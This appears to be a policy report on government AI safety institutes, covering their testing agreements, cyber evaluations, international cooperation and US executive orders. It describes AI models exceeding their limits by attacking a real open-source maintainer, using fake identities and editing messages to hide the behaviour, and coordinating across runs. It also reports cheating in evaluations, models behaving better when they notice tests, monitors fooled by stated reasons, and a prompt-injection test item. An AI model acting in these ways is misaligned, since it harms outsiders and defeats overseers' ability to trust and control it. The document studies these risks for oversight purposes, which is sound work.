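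### The agreement with the developer

The US center made its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They provided for the center's access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, as the center was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

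Under the new agreements, the center tests models before and after public release and does research with the companies. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some of the testing can take place in classified facilities. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The announcement is much vaguer about what the companies must do in return. It includes no minimum time for testing, no promise to wait for the results before a launch, and no duty to fix the problems testers find, though the center hopes for "voluntary product improvements".

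The British arrangements are just as voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day in May, covering dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Five months later, AISI told developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for them.

### What the testers receive

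The simplest form of access is the public interface, where testers see what any customer sees. This is of limited use for measuring dangerous abilities, because when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester learns that it refuses such a request but not whether it could have helped.

Developers therefore often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, according to CAISI. The UK institute can also switch off developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. The institutes still need the ordinary version, because a criminal has to get past the safeguards before he can use the model's abilities. Raconteur reports that the UK institute's tests of 22 models involved 1.8 million attempts to get round safeguards or make the models do something illicit. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, roughly one for every 29 attempts, and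 no model resisted them all.

Internal information is the hardest to get. It includes the model's full written reasoning, which developers often show customers only in summary, and documents about how they trained the model. An institute that has the reasoning but not the training information can often establish that a model misbehaves but not why. In one 2026 investigation, the UK institute had the full reasoning of every model it analysed, but it could not determine whether a fault came from the way Anthropic had trained its model because it lacked detailed information about the training.

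### Choosing the tasks and the yardstick

The UK institute planned from the start to test models before and after release, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. In October 2024, the AI Security Institute explained that it had concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. This focus assigns scarce specialists to the models most likely to surprise them, although a cheaper model with ten times as many users could do more harm in total.

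The tasks depend on the risk being tested. An institute can test scientific knowledge quickly with a benchmark of a few hundred questions. Cyber tests have become more elaborate. The UK institute began in 2023 by probing models in conversation, then moved to "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. It now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes dozens of steps.

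Testers also have to decide how much computing power to allow, and they usually set the limit in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The institute found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model on the same task under different limits and correctly report quite different scores.

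Testers also need something to compare a score with. For human experts, they often estimate how many hours the experts would need instead of having them do the tasks. Older models are easier to compare, since testers can give them the same tasks with the same limit. But once every leading model can solve a set of tasks, those tasks no longer show which model is better.

Finally, testers have to check how the model got its answers. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reading the records is slow because a single attempt can run to millions of words, so the institute has built software to help.

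### What the developer and the public learn

Institutes share their findings with developers in private. In the United States, government testers also report to the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that the center brings together to discuss national security risks from AI.

The public learns much less. When Raconteur counted those 22 tested models, the UK institute had published only two detailed evaluations. It has since become more open and published reports on several leading models in 2026. The US center has apparently stopped publishing reports on the leading American models.

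It makes sense to keep methods for bypassing a model's safeguards secret until the developer has repaired those safeguards, but the fact that a test took place need not be secret.

### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK institute, AISI, published its test results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

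The harder test was a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full takeover. The institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A bank's head of security who reads this result may want to know how worried to be. The result shows that the model can carry out a long attack without human help. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a success as a lower bound on ability, meaning that the model can do at least this much. But the paper also warns that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

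The attack in the test range began inside the network, so the model never had to break in. Nobody was defending the network, much of the usual security software was missing, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The result therefore does not show that the model has a 30% chance of breaking into a bank. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

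The 30% is also a rough figure because it comes from only ten attempts. By the usual statistical standard (a 95% confidence interval), the true success rate on this range could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The newer version was probably better, but chance could easily explain the difference on this range alone.

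Even the low end may be good enough for an attacker, however. If each attempt succeeds 7% of the time, independently of the others, ten attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. At a 30% success rate, the chance is 97%. A criminal who can try many small companies cares about the best attempt, not the average one. His odds are worse against a single bank, because the first failure may alert the staff.

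Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute pointed out that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching it. That caution proved justified when the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of its 10 attempts. The institute had also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, and a customer with more money could have let it continue.

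Cheating can make a score unreliable even as a lower bound. If a model reaches the flag by a shortcut that exists only because of a mistake in the test, its success does not demonstrate the skill the testers wanted to measure. A score can therefore be too low because the budget ran out or too high because the test was flawed, and readers cannot detect either problem from the percentage alone.

### A Chinese model that anyone would soon be able to download

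An institute can also test a model without a special agreement if the model is already on sale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The British and American bodies tested the model together and published a preliminary note on 23 July.

One test used 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measured how far a model got toward turning each one into a working attack. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The leading models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

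The testers also used The Last Ones, again with a limit of 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while two of the American models had finished it six and seven times.

On this range, Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier, in February. That gap is in line with the UK institute's separate estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The result also means that an ability no model had shown before April was available in July from a company with no testing agreement with either government.

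The practical gap between the models may be smaller than the gap in their scores. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but customers get those models with the safeguards on, so they may refuse a criminal's requests. Kimi K3 is weaker but would probably comply, since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

CAISI disclosed that the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the two bodies could run, and that Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from the browser test alone, while the other models' scores came from a wider range of tasks. The finding that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models is fairly reliable, because it trailed them by wide margins on both tests. The size of the gap in general hacking ability is much less certain.

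### The test that reached real people

In late July 2026, models being tested by the UK's AISI took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the models access to the open internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. There were 19 such actions across 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

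*Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 was supposed to find a piece of data in a simulated company network. When its first attempts failed, it found that a machine in the network sometimes connected to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It then tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, apparently so that the machine would download it. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

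One agent also left public instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The runs were supposed to be separate, so this matters for anyone running tests in parallel.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but this was partly luck, or at least due more to the caution of strangers than to the institute's precautions.

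The institute blamed its own test design as well as the model. Errors in some task instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary. The institute had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the behaviour began, it had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

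Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, which called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". That response emphasised the testing, but in October both organisations published longer investigations that examined the model itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, which is too many to treat as a one-off.

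### Why the model carried on

During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. The institute wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

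After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm.

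An honest mistake would have disappeared as the evidence accumulated, so this is fairly strong evidence against one. Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They found that the model often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

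Anthropic suggested "momentum", according to Deutscher. On this account, the model keeps going because the summary and its own earlier actions imply that someone has already approved the plan. The replays cannot easily separate the two explanations, because they all started from a summary in which the attack was already under way. The institute also ran 100 simulated scenarios with new challenges, and other models attacked outsiders in these too. So the behaviour doesn't depend on that one summary, although momentum could also build up within a new run.

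XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations also disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues thought awareness might explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, which did not attack at all. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often for the results to mean much. This is a serious problem for institutes, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test will score well on the tests meant to detect its bad behaviour.

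### How a state body should run tests

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most of its work by 1 October, having tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and revised how it designs them. Internet access used to be the default for this kind of test, but staff must now justify it each time.

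These changes are sensible, though they may make tests less realistic because a real attacker has internet access. The testers mainly wanted the models to be able to download tools, and a network that allowed only approved downloads would have served most of that purpose. Where a test needs a public website, a convincing copy is safer, although models are getting better at spotting copies.

The investigation also suggests that monitors should track what a model does rather than rely on its stated reasons. A monitor that reads "the target is simulated" may flag nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason. A test should stop when a model tries to send malicious code to a public website, whatever explanation the model gives.

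A state body has a further reason for care because the maintainer never agreed to take part. A company that exposes strangers to an experiment can expect complaints to a regulator, but no regulator oversees the UK institute's tests. The institute partly made up for this by telling GitHub before publishing, helping to notify the people affected, and giving Anthropic's researchers and the independent evaluator METR access to the records. It deserves credit for doing this voluntarily, but a standing rule would be better, since the next institute to have such an accident may be less forthcoming.

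### Does testing make releases safer?

Supporters of government testing argue that it makes models safer when they are released, because institutes find faults that developers have missed and developers prefer to fix the faults they know about.

There is decent evidence that institutes find faults. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. In February 2026 the institute also described an automated method for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended systems, and it has tested the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

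Developers sometimes act on the findings. In September 2025 OpenAI said the US center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Combined with another trick, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said government testers had found a way around its safeguards that led it to restructure them, a bigger change than fixing a single flaw. Both companies had an interest in looking responsive, but their accounts are specific enough to be believable.

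So testing has improved safeguards, but there seems to be no public case in which a developer postponed or cancelled a launch because of an institute's finding. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent were found when the product was already on the market. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but it had decided to do so before the UK institute published its results, and it had its own evidence of the model's hacking skill.

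The objection that access is by invitation became much stronger in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold back new models. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without giving it to the UK institute, which the company had never done before. The institute still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week. Its access to frontier models depended on decisions in Washington and San Francisco that it could not influence.

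GPT-6 Astra also illustrates the objection that nobody has to act. OpenAI released it on 3 September. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model attempted unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The same kind of behaviour had caused the July incident. OpenAI may have known of the problem earlier and taken precautions, but no rule required it to.

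By contrast, doubts about safeguards clearly held back a model over the summer, when the US government banned exports of an earlier Mythos generation. Jones reports that the Commerce Department had raised concerns that users could bypass the guardrails. The ban came from an order, not a testing agreement.

This evidence suggests that voluntary testing leads companies to fix easy faults but has much less effect on whether and when they release a model. This conclusion is tentative because confidentiality hides evidence both for and against it. If a company had delayed a launch to fix something, or ignored a serious warning, the public would not know.

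A rule requiring publication after a delay would reduce this uncertainty and make it harder to suppress results at the US center. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give its maker a deadline, often 90 days, and then publish. In September 2025, the UK institute was already studying how to adapt this practice to AI safeguards. If its agreements let it publish, after a similar delay, which flaws it had reported and whether the developer had fixed them, outsiders could count both. Some companies might refuse to sign such an agreement, and their refusal would also be useful information.

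## How the institutes work together

When an institute tests a model alone, it cannot easily tell how much of the score is due to the model and how much is due to its testing method. Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network in which their institutes compare methods and occasionally test the same model. The network has no power over its members or over companies.

### The network and its new name

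Governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 that they wanted a network, and the institutes launched it in San Francisco on 21 November. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to include countries with less expertise. It worded these plans cautiously, writing that members might share results from their own tests "as appropriate" and using a similar phrase to qualify its plans in each of the other areas.

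In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to a UK government press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The release lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. These are the ten founding members, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives the same list for July 2026.

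The network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as its British and American members had earlier in the year. Here the new name may be more accurate, because the network had spent its first year mostly on measurement methods. But the founders had also wanted a common understanding of how to reduce the risks, which the new description leaves out.

### Three degrees of cooperation

Institutes can work together more or less closely:

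- **Sharing methods.** They tell each other how they test and agree on good practice.
- **Joint testing.** Several institutes test the same model and compare what they find.
- **Mutual acceptance.** One institute relies on another's result instead of running its own test.

Members of the network share methods. In February 2026 they published a list of points they agreed on, including that testers should state a test's purpose, estimate the uncertainty and let others repeat the work. Their first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), followed in July. It advises testers who compare models to mark every answer in the same way, but lets them word the questions differently for each model if they want to see the best each one can do.

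The guidance covers only tests that software scores automatically. It excludes red-teaming, tests of agents and studies of uplift, so it omits much of what an institute needs to judge cyber and weapons risks. The members plan to write about agents next.

The network ran three joint testing exercises between autumn 2024 and summer 2025, and does not seem to have run a fourth. The British and American institutes also worked as a pair in late 2024, testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. On o1 they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST. Dividing the work this way already requires a little mutual acceptance, since each institute presumably relies on the other for whatever it does not test itself.

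The network as a whole has not reached mutual acceptance of test results. Its guidance excludes how to interpret them, and institutes can hardly rely on each other's scores until they agree what the scores mean. In February, it was still an open question what testers should share and how flexible a common report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

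Two later agreements come closer. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This covers only practices, though, and the two countries are still only exploring coordinated tests. In November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This would make results easier to compare, but nobody is required to accept them, and only four of the nine governments (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) belong to the network.

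### One model, three scores

The first joint exercise shows why it is difficult for institutes to accept each other's results. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. On primary-school maths problems, the Singaporean institute measured a score of 89.9% and the American institute 96.4%, although both had shown the model the same worked examples.

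According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams reviewed each other's code and records to find out why their results differed. The institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their software extracted the final answer differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

A difference on a reading test that included unanswerable questions was harder to resolve. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in America's. The American team had written more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the others had kept their instructions basic. The scores differed because the institutes had given the model different amounts of help, not because anyone had made a mistake, and a government that saw only one score could easily misread it.

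The second exercise tested two open-weight models in ten languages, without American participation. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in mid-2025, was the largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested AI agents. The United States was again absent. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking.

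In the tests led by Singapore, two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in English and then in Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. One model was large and closed, and the other was smaller and open-weight. Both used simulated tools, so no real money or data was at risk.

Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. Other tasks were innocent but contained a trap. For example, the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a third party, and it failed if it obeyed. In others the user was careless, such as by asking the agent to post tweets, one of which included a password.

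People who knew the language marked each attempt. The larger model passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. The larger model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language, which is about as wide as the average gap between the two models. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but this pattern held only for the larger model.

Some of the variation between languages came from the testing itself. Each institute graded the languages its own people knew, and some graders were more willing than others to call a case impossible to judge. Translation errors broke some of the tools. Each score also comes from a single run, and with 156 tasks, chance alone could move it by up to about eight percentage points either way. The widest gaps between languages are probably too big to be due to chance, but many of the smaller ones could be.

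A pass did not always mean the agent had been careful. The Canadian team found that the smaller model scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. They attributed this to incompetence, because the agent was worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Two other models also marked the attempts, to test whether software could replace the human markers. They disagreed with the humans on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the models marking it classed the request as harmless. An institute that relied on automatic marking would therefore tend to rate agents as safer than one that used human markers.

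For the hacking tests, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two openly released models 119 challenges, ten times each, and varied one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference, and none mattered as much as the choice of challenges. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, though the UK institute has found elsewhere that the limit can matter a great deal. One model did worse when the testers raised the "temperature", which controls how random its output is.

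The testers also found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one challenge, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the main aim of the exercise was better testing methods, "not ranking models". The exercise did well by that standard. It also shows roughly how much an institute would need to know about another institute's test before relying on the score.

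### China, Germany and the United States

China is outside the network. Its association debuted a few months after the network's launch, and the mission statement has no procedure for admitting new members. An invitation to China also seems politically unlikely, because NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US center takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

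China's absence from the network matters little for sharing methods, because the guidance is public and Chinese laboratories can read it. The members can also test Chinese open-weight models without China's help, as Britain and America did with Kimi K3, but usually not before release. If a Chinese laboratory were the first to discover a dangerous ability, it could not use the network to warn the members.

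Germany had no institute when the network began. It takes part only through the EU, whose AI Office holds the EU's seat. The AI Office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). France has its own seat in addition to the EU's, so EU membership does not rule out a German one. The July 2026 list predates the start of Germany's provisional institute, so Germany's absence from it does not indicate a refusal.

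Germany would have good reason to ask. Its institute focuses first on cyber risks to national security, an area the EU treaties leave to member states, while the AI Office mainly enforces a law. The German government may never receive information that an ally shares with the Office in confidence.

The United States is a founding member of the network, but its center must also guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The country helped lead the first joint testing exercise, missed the next two, and then hosted the San Diego meeting. It has done little joint testing but has still influenced the network's methods, because the network's guidance builds largely on a NIST draft.

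These roles conflict less while the members discuss only methods. A common method would help the EU AI Office defend a finding against an American company, which the center might not like. But it would also discourage the Office from creating its own unusual test, which American companies would dislike more. The conflict grows once members have to decide which results are unacceptable. That may be partly why the guidance avoids interpretation, although interpreting results would be difficult even without politics.

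Membership in the network also gives an institute little protection when a government wants to restrict its access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute, the network's coordinator.

### Could one country's test serve the others?

Companies would gain if institutes accepted each other's test results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies will not want to arrange access in many different ways, give the same information repeatedly, or wait through repeated tests that produce the same evidence. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns of "a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes". Institutes would gain too, since one could specialise in biology while another studied the inner workings of models. Fewer outside bodies would also have access to an unreleased model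 with its safeguards off.

Chemical safety offers a precedent. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice. Inspectors check the laboratories, and each country still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical.

The savings for AI would be small now because few governments test unreleased models. They would grow if Japan, Germany and the planned Australian regulator all began asking for access.

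The main objection to countries relying on each other's test results is that their institutes have different mandates. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* says that how each institute should work is "very much up to the interpretation of each". An institute's mandate affects what it tests, how hard it looks for faults and what it publishes, so a country that relies on its results also accepts those choices.

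Institutes can work together even when they focus on different subjects. For example, Australia could accept the result of an American test of hacking ability and do its own testing of whether a bank's chatbot misleads customers.

Differences in motive are more serious. If the US center kept quiet about bad results for American models, a country that relied on its reports would be misled too. Wählisch points out that any institute, in any country, may lose access to a company's models if it criticises the company too forcefully, and that companies can cite government testing without disclosing what the testers found. If the institutes accepted each other's results, such an empty endorsement would count in ten places instead of one.

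Repeating tests can also catch errors, whatever the institutes' mandates. If Britain and America had accepted Singapore's first maths score in 2024, all three would have underrated the model, and nobody would have found the fault in the method.

Publishing the full records would solve much of this problem, because outsiders could check how the tests were graded. Publication works least well for weapons-related tests, where the details are dangerous and the model may be unreleased. Even the Canadian institute, which has argued for maximum transparency, would withhold sensitive details about weapons and ways around safeguards.

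Governments that already share secrets will therefore probably be the first to accept those results from each other. Britain and Canada plan to report sensitive information on AI through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. For cooperation beyond that alliance, *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) proposes that the two bodies align how they set and measure risk thresholds, so that each can recognise the other's measurements.

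The institutes could sensibly start by accepting each other's measurements but not each other's conclusions, and only for tests whose method the members have already agreed on. Each institute could also repeat a few of the others' tests, chosen at random. Companies would still avoid most duplicate testing, and a tester who left out an awkward result would run a real risk of a colleague abroad finding it.

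## What an executive order on AI can do

The institutes depend on agreements that a company can refuse to sign. A US president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress or a company's consent. But the order is mainly an instruction to the government's own officials, and it binds a company only if Congress has already given the president a power that applies to that company.

### Orders, statutes, rules, memoranda and agreements

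An executive order is a signed, written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. It has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already has under the Constitution or an act of Congress. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, notes that no statute defines the term or gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, though it is widely accepted that they can.

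| | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it ends | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive order** | The president | Federal agencies; companies only through a power from Congress | This president or a later one revokes it, a court strikes it down, or Congress overrides it | The president, through officials he can usually dismiss |
| **Statute** | Congress, with the president's signature or over his veto | Anyone it covers | Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down, or it expires | Agencies, prosecutors and courts, and sometimes private citizens |
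| **Agency rule** | An agency, using a power from a statute | Anyone the statute lets the agency regulate | The agency repeals it by a new rule, or a court or Congress cancels it | The agency and the courts |
| **Presidential memorandum** | The president | The same as an executive order | The same as an executive order | The same as an executive order |
| **Voluntary agreement** | An agency and a company | Only those who sign | Usually, either side withdraws | Generally nobody, beyond any confidentiality terms |

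A memorandum differs from an executive order mainly in whether the government must publish it. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, must print most orders that affect the public, but it prints a memorandum only if the president decides that the memorandum has general legal effect. The Justice Department considers a directive's legal force to depend on its substance rather than its title.

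An agency rule takes longer to make and to undo than an executive order, because the agency generally has to publish a draft, consider comments and explain its decision. Presidents don't have to take these steps, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that the statute requiring them does not let courts review a president's own actions. A company that objects to an order therefore usually sues the agency that carries it out.

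A president can easily reverse an earlier president's order. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to put up a notice telling workers that they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can prevent such reversals by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with some sanctions on Russia. Congress seldom cancels an order itself, since the president can veto the attempt. One study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

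### How an order reaches a company

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could stop them. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Courts still use the framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in the case, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

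If a president, citing no statute, ordered every AI company to stop training large models, his legal position would be roughly the same as Truman's when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, an action the Supreme Court struck down. The same order would have the strongest possible legal basis if Congress had passed an act allowing such a pause in an emergency.

Congress has delegated many powers that could affect a technology company. One of the broadest is in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require firms to put defence-related contracts first. President Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. The Act also lets the president collect information by requiring reports from any person and inspecting their records and premises (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*).

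The government can also put conditions on what it buys, but these too must comply with statutes. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an executive order barring federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced workers during a lawful strike.

### The reporting duty in Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order applied mainly to the government, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. The order gave agencies dozens of tasks, from hiring AI specialists to assessing the risks of AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure.

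The main exception was section 4.2, which cited the Defense Production Act. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the commerce secretary had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or intended to. These are, roughly, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. The companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attackers;
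- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done in response. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, this covered any the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

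This was only a duty to report information to the government. The interim wording covered just the tests a company had chosen to run, so a company that ran none would have had no results to report. Section 4.2 also did not let the government delay a release, so a developer could have reported that its model helped novices make a pathogen and put the model on sale the next day.

Section 4.2 also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, in which Congress lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Biden told the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

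It is debatable whether the Defense Production Act let the president demand the results of AI tests. The government's best argument was the Act's text, which applies the power to "any person", leaves much to the president's discretion, and defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The argument against rests on the Act's purpose. The president may demand information needed to administer or enforce the Act, which is largely about whether the country can produce enough of what it needs for its defence. A report on steel capacity plainly helps with that, but it is harder to see how a report on whether a chatbot explains nerve agents would. The government's case was probably strong for computing clusters and weaker for red-teaming results. Biden's successor revoked the order before the courts had settled the question.

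The fine for refusing to provide information was also small. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the maximum at $10,000, which is negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. The statute also allows up to a year in prison for a wilful refusal, which executives might take more seriously. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

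### Was a given model covered?

Section 4.2 required the commerce secretary to define which models had to be reported. Until the secretary did so, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications.

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters (its learned numbers) on every piece of text, there is a simple approximation:

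operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

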